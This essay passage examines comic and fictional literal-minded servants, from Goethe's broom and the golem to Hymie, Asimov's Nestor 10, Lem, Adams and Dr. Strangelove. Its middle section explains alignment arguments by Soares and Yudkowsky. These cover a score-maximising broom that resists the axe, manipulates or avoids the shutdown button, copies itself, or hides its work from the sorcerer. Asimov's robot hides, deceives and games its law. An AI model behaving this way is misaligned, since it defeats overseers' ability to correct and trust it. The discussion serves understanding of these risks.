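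Goethe's apprentice forgets the word that stops the spell, but Lucian's apprentice, Eucrates, learned only how to start it. Lucian's version is the harsher warning about machines, because even a perfect memory would not have kept Eucrates from flooding the house.

Paul Dukas turned the ballad into an orchestral piece, which he published in 1897 and labelled a scherzo, Italian for "joke". Singer (2014), in *No Mickey Mouse Tale*, traces the story from Dukas to Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), where Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice to Dukas's music. The scene has no dialogue, so Mickey uses gestures to show the broom what to do. He then falls asleep, dreams of commanding the stars, and wakes up floating in the water the broom has brought in.

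Disney's largest change is to the chopping. In Lucian and Goethe, a single blow splits the enchanted servant in two, which doubles the trouble. Mickey hacks the broom to splinters, and each splinter grows into a complete broom with arms and buckets. Hundreds of them march to the well. Mickey tries to bail out the room with one bucket, then looks for a remedy in the sorcerer's book while the water spins him around. The axe causes most of the disaster in the film, whereas in the older versions it makes a bad situation somewhat worse.

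### The golem and the Passover water

Jewish legend has a similar servant, the golem, a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with sacred letters or names. The most famous golem belongs to Rabbi Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, who died in 1609. In Jewish Magazine's *The Golem and the Passover Connection*, the rabbi's wife is worn out from preparing for Passover and asks the golem to fill the kitchen barrel from the well, so he goes back and forth with his bucket. In the Atlanta Jewish Times' *The Golem of Prague*, he carries on until the kitchen floods and somebody tells him to stop. Another time he fishes all day, and when he hears that there are too many fish, he tips the whole basket back into the lake.

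The tale is much newer than the rabbi. It comes from Yudl Rosenberg's *The Golem and the Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal of Prague* (Warsaw, 1909), which has a chapter titled "How Yossele the Golem Carried Water for Passover". Rosenberg passed the book off as an eyewitness account by the Maharal's son-in-law, and Leiman (2002), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, calls it a literary hoax. *The Golem of Montreal*, in the Jewish Review of Books, allows that Rosenberg may have drawn loosely on nineteenth-century legends.

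In the early legends of the Maharal's golem, the golem fetches water but apparently never causes a flood. The US National Endowment for the Humanities dates the first of these stories, in which he is a servant who fetches water and chops wood, to the first third of the nineteenth century. In Leopold Weisel's 1847 version, translated in Sefaria's *The Golem*, he does such chores all week. When the rabbi forgets to take the holy name out of the golem's mouth before the Sabbath, the golem runs wild in the streets and tears down houses. Weisel compares him to the broom in Goethe's poem.

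Singer repeats a report, which the historian Gershom Scholem cited, that Goethe heard about the golem in the Prague ghetto and based the ballad on it. This is doubtful, because Goethe wrote the ballad before the earliest known record of the Maharal's golem, and Lucian's story already had the spell, the absent master and the axe. Rosenberg, or someone before him, is at least as likely to have borrowed the golem's flood from the story of the apprentice.

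Nobody chops the golem, and he carries water at a steady pace until someone thinks to tell him to stop. The problem is almost entirely his literal reading of the order, since a human helper would take "fill the barrel" to mean that the work ends when the barrel is full. He also takes the complaint about his mistake literally, so the household ends up with no fish.

### Why it gets funnier as it gets worse

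Bergson's account of rigidity fits the broom as well as the genie. He also compared one kind of comic scene to a snowball that grows as it rolls. A visitor rushes into a drawing room and knocks into a lady, who spills her tea over an old gentleman, who slips against a window, which falls on a policeman's head in the street. Soon the whole police force is out. Each step follows from the one before, but the result is absurdly out of proportion to the cause. Bergson thought such a scene is even funnier when all the effort brings the person back to where he started.

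He explained repetition with a jack-in-the-box. A child pushes the jack down, it springs up, and the child pushes harder. The apprentice's axe combines the two toys, because when the apprentice chops the broom in half to stop it, two brooms get up.

The repetition also lets a viewer see success turn into disaster before the axe appears, without any change in the machine. Goethe's apprentice is delighted by the broom's first trip to the river and still pleased by the second. Some trips later the tub is full and he is terrified, though the broom is doing exactly what it did before.

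In Suls's model, an ending that matches the prediction gets no laugh. That looks like a problem for the model, because most viewers know what is coming by the second or third blow. But the apprentice expects relief every time, and viewers can enjoy the clash between his expectation and theirs. They may also foresee more brooms but not how many.

The numbers rise faster than most people would guess. Suppose each broom carries a 10-litre bucket and makes one trip a minute, and each blow doubles the number of brooms. The last column gives the time those brooms would need to fill a 20-square-metre room to a depth of one metre, which takes 20,000 litres.

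| Blows | Brooms | Litres a minute | Time to flood the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 4 | 16 | 160 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | about 1 hour |

If the apprentice had not used the axe, he would have had more than a day to find his master. After five blows he has about an hour, and 31 of every 32 litres come from brooms he made. Bailing with a bucket at the same speed as one broom would reduce the flow from 320 litres a minute to 310.

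Doubling overstates how fast the snowball grows, though. An axe that splits one broom at a time adds one broom per cut, so five cuts give six brooms and 60 litres a minute. To reach 32, the apprentice would need 31 cuts, splitting every broom in each round. Bergson described the snowball as growing by arithmetical progression, which is slower than doubling. In Disney's version, splinters also become brooms, so a single cut can add more than one.

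### The broom's score

In 2017 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, gave a talk at Google about Mickey's broom, which MIRI transcribed in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares was tired of articles that illustrate AI risk with the killer robot from the *Terminator* films. A newspaper had once quoted him making fun of the habit and printed a picture of the Terminator next to the quotation. He thought *Fantasia* was much more realistic. In an interview with Nautilus, *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018), he explained that the broom does its job all too well, without rebelling or developing a will of its own.

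Soares imagines that Mickey writes a program for the broom. It gives each outcome a score, *U*:

- *U* = 1 if the cauldron is full
- *U* = 0 if the cauldron is empty

The program estimates the average score that each available action would bring and picks one with a high average. Because the score can only be 1 or 0, the average is the probability that the cauldron is full. At first this produces sensible behaviour, because the cauldron is empty and fetching water greatly raises that probability.

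The trouble starts when the cauldron looks full and the program is, for example, 99.9% sure that it is, for an average score of 0.999. The remaining 0.1% covers possibilities such as a slow leak, or a meaning of "full" that requires water slightly above the brim. If each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt, the first raises the score to 0.9995 and the second to 0.99975. After ten, the doubt is about one in a million, and an eleventh still raises the score slightly. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the score subtracts nothing for extra buckets.

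Mickey's own preferences would need a longer list. Soares's version keeps the 1 for a full cauldron but adds −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and many other terms. If an extra bucket carries a 1% risk of flooding the workshop, Mickey loses 0.1 on average to gain 0.0005, but the broom's program counts only the gain.

The +0.2 for a funny outcome is a joke, but one can take it seriously. A full cauldron and a dry floor are worth 1 to Mickey, while a full cauldron and a funny flood are worth 1 − 10 + 0.2, or −8.8. For a cinema audience, whose own floor stays dry, the same flood scores 1.2, the best result possible. This is roughly the benign violation view in numbers, with the distance of the film removing the −10.

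Soares points out that the goal looked modest, since Mickey didn't offer a point per bucket, which would obviously have encouraged flooding. The program had no stopping point because it was raising a probability that could always go a little higher. Later in the talk, which he also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, he adds that a person told to keep looking for better actions might get bored, but a programmer can write a search that "never gets bored." That makes the broom a good deadpan optimiser, a character that goes to any length for one goal without showing feeling or doubt.

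The same score explains why such a broom would resist the axe, even without a fear of death. Suppose the cauldron has a 99.9% chance of staying full if the broom keeps working, and a 95% chance if Mickey chops it up and nobody refills the cauldron after a leak. Dodging the axe then raises the expected score by 0.049, about a hundred times as much as adding the next bucket. Soares borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent out for milk takes the safer road because it can't bring the milk home if it's dead.

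Mickey could add a suspend button and give the program a score of 1 for shutting down once somebody presses it. But if shutting down is certain to succeed and filling the cauldron is only 99.9% certain, the program gains 0.001 by getting somebody to press the button. If shutting down is the harder task, it gains by keeping people away from the button. A correction can make the two options equally attractive, but by Soares's account, the program then behaves as if no one will ever press the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will let someone delete the wiring as useless code, or build a helper that ignores the button. In 2017 he knew of no method that avoided all of these problems.

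The film may not show any of this. The broom in *Fantasia* doesn't dodge, and a much simpler machine, with an instruction to fetch water and none to stop, would look the same on screen without estimating anything. Lucian's pestle, whose whole order is to be a water-carrier, fits that description better than it fits Soares's. The two machines call for different precautions, because anyone who can reach the plug can stop the simple one, while a machine that looks ahead may already have made sure that nobody can unplug it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the same scene in a talk at Stanford in 2016, admitted that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. The calculation has to be justified without the film, and it holds only for machines that actually work by increasing a score.

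### A penalty for side effects

The obvious fix is to penalize the broom for the mess. Yudkowsky examined this idea in the Stanford talk, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* summarizes. The new score is the old one minus a penalty for impact, meaning how much the broom has changed the world.

Subtracting impact from the broom's score works with convenient numbers. Suppose quietly filling the cauldron has an impact of 0.2 and a flood has an impact of 5. The quiet filling then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the flood scores 1 − 5 = −4, and doing nothing scores 0, so the broom fills the cauldron and stops. Even a tiny penalty per bucket would keep the broom from endlessly adding water to become more certain that the cauldron is full. With a penalty of 0.0001 per bucket, a broom that starts at 99.9% certainty adds three more buckets but not a fourth, which would gain only 0.00006. But if someone sets the impact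 of an ordinary filling at 1.5, the broom scores highest by doing nothing.

Defining impact is much harder. Yudkowsky first tries counting the things an action disturbs. This seems to work while the program has a simple model of the workshop. Once its model includes gravity, every movement of a bucket pulls very slightly on everything else, including the moon. Every action then disturbs the same enormous number of things and carries the same penalty, *k*. A quiet filling and a flood both score 1 − *k*, so the penalty no longer stops the broom from pursuing the last 0.1%.

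His second attempt penalizes the machine for how far things have moved from where they would have been if it had done nothing. Gravity is no longer a problem, because its effects are tiny. But a machine that cures a patient's cancer would now have a reason to make sure the patient still died, so that the death statistics stayed the same. And where small disturbances grow, as they are thought to in the weather, everything will end up somewhere else whatever the machine does, so it may as well move things as it likes. The machine might also trick people into believing it had done nothing. In the workshop, a broom with this penalty might fill the cauldron and then hide it from the sorcerer, because finding it full would change what he did next.

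So the penalty does prevent the film's flood if the broom has a simple model of the world and somebody has set the penalties sensibly. Mickey still has to specify which changes he minds, and those are the terms he left out in the first place. Soares's notes list other ideas from the time, including "mild optimization", which would have the broom not try too hard. That comes closest to what people expect of a helper fetching water, but in 2017 it was still a research problem.

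### Who makes it worse

These stories contain two kinds of escalation, which are easy to confuse because both end in a flood. The machine escalates when it keeps adding water to a full cauldron or takes further steps to protect its goal. The human escalates by panicking and using the axe. In the worked example, the machine accounts for the first 10 litres a minute and the human for the other 310.

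Most of the laughs come from the apprentice rather than the broom, whose twentieth trip wouldn't be especially funny without Mickey in the room. The big comic moment comes after he chops up the broom and believes he has won. What follows is surprising, but then it makes sense, because he attacked the broom without cancelling the order. It is also easier to laugh at him than at someone in real danger, because he caused the trouble himself, he is wet rather than hurt, and the audience knows the sorcerer will be back. Singer calls the procession of brooms frightening, however, and Disney's hundreds of brooms probably come close to spoiling the joke. Mickey's helpless bailing makes it easier to laugh again.

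In Yudkowsky's talk, the escalation comes from the machine instead of the human. Mickey tries to switch the broom off and finds that it has built many others to keep the cauldron full in case something happens to the first. In the film, Mickey creates all the extra brooms himself by chopping up the first one with an axe. The change better illustrates Yudkowsky's worry, since a capable machine might well make copies of itself as a precaution. But it removes the mistake that people laugh at, because the extra brooms already exist when Mickey tries to stop the first.

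Some of the comedy returns in how he presents the fixes. He proposes one, gives his listeners fifteen seconds to think about what might go wrong, and then tells them. Later he proposes another and gives them ten seconds. Each fix the researchers try produces a new failure, just as each blow of the apprentice's axe produces a new broom.

A viewer who has laughed at Mickey has learned something useful about hasty repairs, but may also conclude that the apprentice was the whole problem and that a calmer or better-trained person would have managed. All three versions of the story encourage this conclusion by bringing back a master who knows the word. Soares's argument has no such master, because he held that even well-intentioned experts didn't know how to give a very capable machine a safe goal. In 2017 he asked for more research. By April 2026 he was proposing to stop developing advanced AI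 altogether, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

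## Literal servants and robots in comic fiction

People expect a human servant, unlike the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", to know what the person giving an order has in mind. A writer who wants a servant to obey only the words therefore has to give a reason, usually mischief or innocence.

### The journeyman and the maid

Till Eulenspiegel, the hero of a German book of pranks published in Strasbourg around 1510, takes orders literally out of mischief. In much of the book he hires himself out to craftsmen and ruins their work by doing exactly what they say. When a baker in Brunswick leaves him to work alone one night, Eulenspiegel asks what he should bake. The baker, who thinks a journeyman ought to know, sarcastically tells him to bake owls and monkeys, and Eulenspiegel fills the shop with them by morning. The baker makes him pay for the dough and throws him out, and Eulenspiegel sells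 the owls and monkeys outside a church for more than he paid.

The baker meant "bread, of course", which Grice would call an implicature, and Eulenspiegel understood him perfectly well. Goethe remarked that the book's main jokes all depend on everyone else speaking figuratively and Eulenspiegel taking them at their word. The joke is on the baker, who insults Eulenspiegel and then relies on his goodwill. He can hardly complain of disobedience. Eulenspiegel resembles the hostile granter of the wish tales, but pretends to be a literal one. His pranks can be nasty. When a brewer tells him to boil the hops, he boils the brewer's dog, whose name is Hopf.

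Amelia Bedelia, the well-meaning maid in Peggy Parish's 1963 American picture book, starts work for Mr. and Mrs. Rogers, who leave her a list of chores and go out for the day. They ask her to dust the furniture, so she sprinkles it with dusting powder. They ask her to draw the drapes, so she sketches them. She puts the lights out by hanging the bulbs on the clothesline, and she dresses the chicken in clothes.

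Like the genie's, most of Amelia's readings are grammatical. "Dust" can mean to take dust off or to put it on, as a cook does with sugar, and Amelia finds the instruction odd because at her own house they *un*dust the furniture. Her employers have gone out, like Goethe's sorcerer, so she can't ask anyone, and they don't see the results until she has finished the list.

Here readers laugh at the servant instead. Parish taught third grade at the Dalton School in Manhattan, and the idea came partly from pupils who mixed up the meanings of words. Readers not much older than those pupils can enjoy knowing better than a grown woman. Hobbes's "sudden glory" includes the pleasure of being better off than one used to be, and a child who learned last year what "draw the drapes" means is in that position. By 2013 the series had sold more than 35 million copies.

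Mrs. Rogers is about to dismiss Amelia when Mr. Rogers pops a forkful of Amelia's lemon meringue pie into his wife's mouth. Amelia keeps her job, and Mrs. Rogers adapts to her by learning to write "undust the furniture" and "close the drapes". This works because Amelia wants to please her, but each rewording fixes only one chore, and the misunderstandings continue in a series that ran to 41 books.

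### Hymie the robot

The American sitcom *Get Smart* (1965–1970), a parody of spy films, features Hymie, an armed robot who shares Amelia's innocence and looks like a man in a suit. KAOS, the show's organization of villains, built him, and he first appears in "Back to the Old Drawing Board", an episode that IMDb's *Get Smart (TV Series)* dates to 1966. According to a viewer's review on IMDb, the scientist who presents him has him fight a gorilla and take three bullets in the chest. KAOS then sends him after Maxwell Smart, a bumbling agent of the rival service, CONTROL.

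In the best-known joke, somebody asks Hymie to "kill the lights" and he draws his gun and shoots the light switch. Best Classic Bands describes it in an obituary of Dick Gautier, who played Hymie, and adds that Smart constantly had to explain, "It's just an expression, Hymie." Figuratively, "kill" means "turn off", while the literal reading makes little sense because lights aren't alive. Hymie does something in between the two by shooting the switch, which is violent but might also turn the lights off. The genie's customer never got his drink. If Hymie's shot works, Smart does get the darkness he wanted, but with the side effects of a loud noise and a ruined switch.

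Fans in the forum thread *Hymie the Robot, Dick Gautier, RIP* quote another line, "Shake, Hymie", which a person would take as an offer to shake hands but a robot takes as an order to tremble. Smart knows that Hymie is a robot and still talks to him as he would to a person, so he is partly to blame, like the man in the malted joke who doesn't notice whom he is talking to. But *Get Smart* gives viewers little reason to think about Smart's share of the blame. He is an idiot in every scene, with or without Hymie, and the phrase "just an expression" implies that the mistake is Hymie's.

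Smart's explanation of one expression never seems to help Hymie with the next. The sitcom's jokes depend on Hymie not learning the general lesson. His failure to learn it is a poor guide to how today's language models behave.

SF Encyclopedia's *Get Smart* says that "painful literal-mindedness" offsets Hymie's strength and speed, as though it were a safety feature. His defection is a bigger problem for KAOS, which built him as a weapon and loses him to the other side within one episode. He defects because Smart was the first to treat him like a real person, according to TheWrap's *Dick Gautier, 'Get Smart' Actor, Dies at 85*. From KAOS's point of view this is misalignment, and it didn't come from taking an instruction too literally. The show presents it as a happy ending because the makers are villains. Viewers who remember the light switch have probably never thought of the defection as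 a malfunction.

### The same joke as a mystery

In March 1947, nearly twenty years before Hymie, the American writer Isaac Asimov published "Little Lost Robot", about a robot that obeys an equally casual phrase. The story also appears in his collection of linked stories, *I, Robot* (1950). Gerald Black, a young physicist on a research station in the asteroid belt, has just wrecked five days of work. When a robot, Nestor 10, pesters him to repeat an old experiment, Black tells it to "Go lose yourself" amid a long string of insults. The robot hides on a cargo ship among sixty-two identical-looking robots.

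Asimov tells this story in a different sequence from a joke. As New Haven Review's *Isaac Asimov* points out, he begins as great detective stories do, with experts arriving to solve a problem. The reader first learns that a robot is missing and that a ship with sixty-two robots now has sixty-three. Black's three-word order comes out only later, when the robot psychologist Susan Calvin questions him. It works as a punchline, and her colleague Peter Bogert laughs. In Suls's model of jokes, a surprise sends the listener looking for a rule that explains it, and here that rule is Black's order. But finding it doesn't end the story, because nobody can tell which robot is lying.

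They can't call the robot back, either. Bogert explains that Black gave the order with the greatest possible urgency and was the person most entitled to give it, so no one can override it. To obey, the robot must now hide well, and it can treat every search as a further test of its obedience.

The danger comes from an earlier change to the robot's rules. Asimov's First Law normally forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. On this station the robots kept dashing into mild radiation to rescue technicians who were in no real danger, so the government ordered a few with only the first part of the law. Calvin argues that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over somebody, knowing it was fast enough to catch it, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight would be safe when the robot did it, and letting it land would be mere inaction. Bogert finds her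 scenario far-fetched, but it is an example of specification gaming, applied to a law instead of an order.

Calvin uses the missing half of the law to look for the robot. She has a weight fall toward a person and knocks it aside at the last moment, three times over with a different obstacle:

| Obstacle | What she expects of the 62 normal robots | What she expects of Nestor 10 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
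| None | They must jump to the rescue | It is free to stay seated | All 63 jump |
| Cables that the robots believe will kill them | They must jump anyway | It must stay seated to save itself | None move |
| Harmless infrared that she has told them is deadly gamma radiation | They stay seated, since dying on the way would save nobody | It recognizes the infrared and jumps | One takes two steps |

The first test fails because Nestor 10 imitates the other robots. The second fails because Nestor 10 has persuaded the others that a robot destroyed on the way can't save anyone and might have saved someone else later. In the third, Calvin uses that argument against Nestor 10. Only robots trained on the station can tell infrared from gamma rays, and Nestor 10 forgets for a moment that the others don't know what it knows.

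Asimov makes his robot more competent than Hymie. Hymie's mistake is obvious, whereas Nestor 10 carries out a silly order brilliantly, and the better it does so, the harder it is to correct. Asimov also makes the harm more immediate. At the end the robot puts an arm on Calvin's shoulder and forces her to the ground, and Black has to knock it out with a burst of real gamma rays. Some comedy survives, mostly at the expense of Black, who protests that he meant the order "only figuratively" and has to repeat his exact swearwords to Bogert so that Calvin can analyse them.

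Asimov doesn't settle whether the robot knew that. Bogert thinks it is just following orders and rather admires its ingenuity. Calvin thinks it could tell from Black's tone that he despised it, and that it now needs to prove itself superior to people. The fan wiki TV Tropes goes further and says the robot understood the phrase and deliberately took it literally as an act of rebellion, which would make it a descendant of Eulenspiegel. The robot's broken speech before it collapses supports both sides. It says it has been told to be lost and must not disobey, but also that it is powerful and intelligent and that a weak master has found it. The robot could have honestly misread the order at first and developed a grudge later, which seems to be roughly what Calvin believes by the end.

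### A machine for everything beginning with N

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem turned the joke back on the master. "How the World Was Saved" comes from *The Cyberiad* (1965), a book of comic tales about the rival inventors Trurl and Klapaucius, and Lem's website reprints it in Michael Kandel's translation as *Lem at Amazon*. Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with n. It makes needles, negligees, noodles and noses, but refuses to make natrium because that is only the Latin for sodium. It explains that if foreign words counted, it could make practically everything, which would go beyond its program.

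Trurl invites Klapaucius to try the machine, and boasts so much that Klapaucius sets out to make it fail. When he asks for Nature, the front yard fills with naturalists, who write heavy volumes and tear up one another's. When he asks for Negative, the machine makes antimatter until a small antiworld glows above their heads. Klapaucius grudgingly accepts this, then orders the machine to do Nothing.

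The machine sits still. Trurl says that this is what his friend asked for, and any sensible listener would agree. But Klapaucius claims victory, saying he wanted Nothing with a capital letter, an active Nothingness rather than the kind that comes from idleness. The machine replies that it knows what Nothingness is, since the word also begins with n, and tells them to take a last look at the world.

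This reverses the usual arrangement, because the machine had already chosen the harmless reading and the human-like customer insisted on the strange one. He did so to win an argument and didn't want what he was asking for. In the notation used earlier for the malted joke, *M*, the set of outcomes that match what he meant, is almost empty. Klapaucius wanted the machine to fail, so no way of obeying him could have satisfied him.

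At first the destruction looks like an improvement, because nonsense, narrow-mindedness, nausea and nepotism all vanish. Klapaucius tells Trurl not to worry, since the machine is only removing things that start with n. The machine replies that it began with n out of familiarity, but that making Nothingness means removing everything, whatever letter it starts with. Then the gruncheons and worches disappear, and Klapaucius screams at the machine to stop.

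The machine does stop, but only after it has destroyed the last of the zits. Klapaucius begs for them back. "But I can't, they're in z," the machine answers. It can bring back nausea, but nothing that begins with a letter other than n. Trurl's limit seemed strong because it ruled out every object except those on a short list, but making one item on that list, "nothing," meant destroying everything else. The limit therefore allowed the machine to destroy things it could not restore.

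The Kirkus review of *The Cyberiad* summarizes the tale as a machine that can do everything almost destroying the universe when somebody asks it to do nothing. This neat summary omits that the machine can only make things whose names begin with N, which is why the damage is permanent.

The world survives because the machine is vain. It explains that if it had made Nothing all at once, nobody would have been left to confirm that it had carried out the order, so it worked slowly and demanded that Klapaucius admit it was a good machine. Wiener worried about machines too fast for anyone to interrupt, and Lem's is slow enough to interrupt only because it wants an audience, which nobody designed it to do.

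Readers can laugh at all this partly because they have never seen a worch. Kandel's made-up words keep the loss at a distance, and "zits" is also an English word for pimples, which few people would miss. Lem uses that distance. In his story, the machine left behind the black gaps between the stars, and Klapaucius goes home hoping that future generations won't notice. A reader who finds the missing zits funny is in the same position as those generations, who can hardly miss things that no one remembers.

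### Forty-two

The hyperintelligent beings in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979) have grander aims than Klapaucius and understand their own request even less. *The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything* reprints the relevant scenes. Tired of arguing about the meaning of life, the beings build a computer called Deep Thought to settle it. Before anyone has connected its data banks, the computer starts from "I think therefore I am" and deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax.

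Two programmers tell the computer Deep Thought that they want the Answer. When it asks what they want the Answer to, they say life, the universe and everything. Deep Thought says that this is tricky but possible, and that the program will take seven and a half million years. When the day comes, a cheering crowd fills the streets, and two men whose ancestors started the program 75,000 generations ago wait in front of the terminal. After several pauses, Deep Thought tells them the answer is forty-two.

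One of the men, Loonquawl, yells at Deep Thought, which replies that it has checked the answer very thoroughly and that the trouble is that they never knew what the question was. In LitCharts' *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the exchange continues with Loonquawl protesting that it was the Ultimate Question. Deep Thought agrees but asks him what that question actually is, and his colleague can only offer "everything". Deep Thought tells them that once they know the question, they will know what the answer means.

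Deep Thought didn't misread a word, and it asked for clarification before it started, which Amelia Bedelia had no chance to do. Its programmers had given it three nouns and thought they had given it a question. Jacobs's Mr. White knew what he wanted the £200 for, and a sensible listener could have worked out the conditions he left unstated, but nobody could have worked out what Deep Thought's programmers meant. They hadn't worked it out themselves, so their words were phrased as a request but had no *M*.

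Deep Thought is still partly to blame. A librarian asked for "the answer" would find out what the question was before searching. A machine that can deduce the existence of income tax could surely have seen that the programmers' reply wasn't a question, and asked again. Deep Thought mentions the problem only after delivering the number, seven million years later. Forty-two may be right, but its users can't use the answer or even check it, and Deep Thought could have told them so at the start.

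In Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the attempted fix adds more of what caused the problem. The apprentice chops up the enchanted broom and gets more brooms fetching water. Deep Thought designs an even bigger computer, the Earth, to find the question that 42 answers. The Earth needs ten million years to do this, and a demolition crew destroys it five minutes before it finishes.

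### The deadpan manner

Much of the joke in Deep Thought's answer is in the delivery, because forty-two is not a very funny number. Adams has the machine speak "with infinite majesty and calm". Lem's machine is also calm when it explains that the missing things will never exist again. Like Mickey's broom, both machines are deadpan, single-minded optimisers. The best-known optimiser of this kind in discussions of AI risk is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would turn the whole world into paperclips.

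To qualify, a robot needs an overriding goal as well as a straight face. The Los Angeles Times' *Dick Gautier, best known as 'Get Smart's' Hymie the robot, dies* (2017) praises Gautier's "deadpan performance", but Hymie has no overriding goal. He shoots one switch and waits for the next order. A blank face can also hide feelings. The blogger culttvblog, in *Get Smart*, describes an episode in which Hymie resents Smart for never inviting him to his club. Nestor 10 does have an overriding goal, and will do almost anything to stay lost, but it isn't deadpan, because by the end it is pleading and boasting.

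The machines' calm is funny mainly because of how the people around them react. Klapaucius screams, Loonquawl yells, and fans of *Get Smart* contrast Gautier's straight face with the exaggerated expressions of Don Adams, who played Smart. People usually judge how bad a mistake is from somebody's voice or face, but the machine uses the same voice for a plate of noodles and the end of the world. Bergson would recognize rigidity in a tone that stays the same when everything else has changed.

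The tone also determines who looks foolish. If Deep Thought had mumbled in embarrassment that forty-two was the best it could do, the audience would laugh at a broken computer. Because it is serene and treats Loonquawl as someone who should have known better, the audience laughs instead at the people who spent seven and a half million years without writing down their question. A machine's serenity is no evidence that it is right, though. Deep Thought says it checked its work, but neither the men nor the reader can tell what it checked the answer against.

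A machine's calm can also be frightening, depending on how near the danger feels. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, politely refuses to let an astronaut back on board, and few people laugh. Black and the other physicists in Asimov's story work under a constant risk of blowing a hole in space, and they can't stand the Nestors' composure. "It's enough to drive you nuts at times," Black tells Calvin. A reader at home may find the same composure charming.

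The machine's manner doesn't have to be flat, either, as long as it never changes to suit the occasion. A second computer in the same Adams novel, on board a stolen spaceship, is relentlessly cheerful. As two missiles close in, it counts down the seconds to impact and sings "You'll Never Walk Alone".

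## Dr. Strangelove and Fail Safe: one plot as comedy and as thriller

Stanley Kubrick's comedy about nuclear war, *Dr. Strangelove*, opened in January 1964, four years before his *2001*. That October the same studio, Columbia Pictures, released *Fail Safe*, a thriller by Sidney Lumet with almost the same plot. In both films, American bombers set out to attack the Soviet Union without the president's order, and the president spends the rest of the story trying to stop them. Comparing the films is close to an experiment on what changes when a director treats an unstoppable system as comedy.

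Kubrick adapted *Red Alert* (1958), a serious novel by Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer. Lumet adapted *Fail-Safe* (1962), a bestseller by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, which the *Saturday Evening Post* serialized during the month of the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Fail-Safe* was so similar to *Red Alert* that Kubrick and George sued. Criterion's essay *Fail Safe* reports that the two sides settled out of court. According to Lumet, one condition was that Columbia would buy his film as well.

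| | *Red Alert* | *Dr. Strangelove* | *Fail Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the attack | A deranged general | A deranged general | An electrical fault that sends out a false order |
| Why nobody can stop it | Only the general knows the recall code | Only the general knows the code, and later one bomber's radio breaks | The Soviets jam the radio, and the pilots have orders to distrust a recall |
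| What the president offers the Soviets | Atlantic City, in exchange for a Soviet city | The bombers' targets and routes | New York, in exchange for Moscow |
| How it ends | The last bomber hits empty land | A doomsday machine makes the Earth's surface uninhabitable | Both cities burn, and the war stops there |

The two films are an imperfect comparison because the attacks have different causes, and audiences had nine months to laugh at Kubrick's version before they could see Lumet's. *Red Alert*, the novel behind Kubrick's film, helps a little because it tells the same story seriously. In *Doctor's Orders* (2009), the critic Bilge Ebiri finds that much of the novel's structure survives in the film. He thinks one could take most of the jokes out of the first half and still have a suspenseful drama.

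### Safeguards that work

In *Dr. Strangelove*, General Jack D. Ripper believes that fluoridated water is a communist plot. He launches his bombers under Plan R, which lets a lower-ranking commander order a nuclear strike if a surprise attack has knocked out his superiors. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009) explains the purpose of such a plan. Deterrence means making an enemy too afraid to attack, and the Soviets would have less to fear if they thought they could escape retaliation by destroying Washington first. Plan R gives up some central control to make retaliation more certain.

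Once the bombers have their orders, their crews switch on a radio device called the CRM 114, which blocks every message that lacks a secret three-letter prefix. This keeps the enemy from faking a recall. Only Ripper knows the prefix. Lindley points out that each measure seems like a good idea alone, but that together they make Ripper's order nearly impossible to reverse.

Three letters allow 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 prefixes. The Pentagon would need about two days to try them all, at roughly ten seconds each. The bombers are two hours from their targets, so the chance of finding the right prefix in time is about 1 in 24. Ripper's second-in-command, a British officer named Mandrake, gets around the lock only because Ripper has doodled on his desk blotter. From the doodles, Mandrake guesses that the prefix combines the initials of "Peace on Earth". Those three letters can go in six orders, which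 would take a minute to try at the same speed.

As a safeguard of their own, the Soviets have buried a set of cobalt bombs that will explode automatically after any nuclear strike on the country or any attempt to disarm them. The president's scientific adviser, the former Nazi Dr. Strangelove, explains that the machine has to work this way. Few people would believe a leader who threatened to destroy the world, since he might lose his nerve, but a machine that "rules out human meddling" makes the threat credible. The designers in Kubrick's film made the machine resist being disarmed on purpose, whereas Nate Soares had to work out why Mickey's broom might resist the axe.

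But the Soviet premier hasn't told anyone about the machine, because he was saving the announcement for the Party Congress the following week. Announcing it might have prevented attacks, though any attack that still happened would have killed everyone. While the machine stays secret, an attack is just as deadly and no one has a new reason to avoid one. The machine also responds to an explosion on Soviet soil whatever the cause, so an accident would set it off too.

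One part does break when a Soviet missile damages Major Kong's bomber, so Kong never hears the recall. But the Soviet air defence is working as intended, and the crew handle the damage well. They fly below the radar and switch to another target, where the Soviets aren't expecting them. Kong crawls into the bomb bay to repair the wiring, and the bomb drops with him sitting on it. The world would have survived if Kong and his crew, who are among the most capable people in the film, had been worse at their jobs.

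The people in the film are often as literal as the machines. Once Mandrake has the prefix, he needs change to call the White House from a pay phone. He tells an American colonel, Bat Guano, to shoot open a Coca-Cola machine, and Guano objects that it is private property. The premier, on the hot line, can't remember the number of his own headquarters and suggests the president try Omsk information. Kubrick exaggerated only a little about the crews. History News Network's *Strangelove on the Square* describes a training film in which the Air Force assured bomber crews they could get home through a nuclear war "if you follow rigidly your flight plan."

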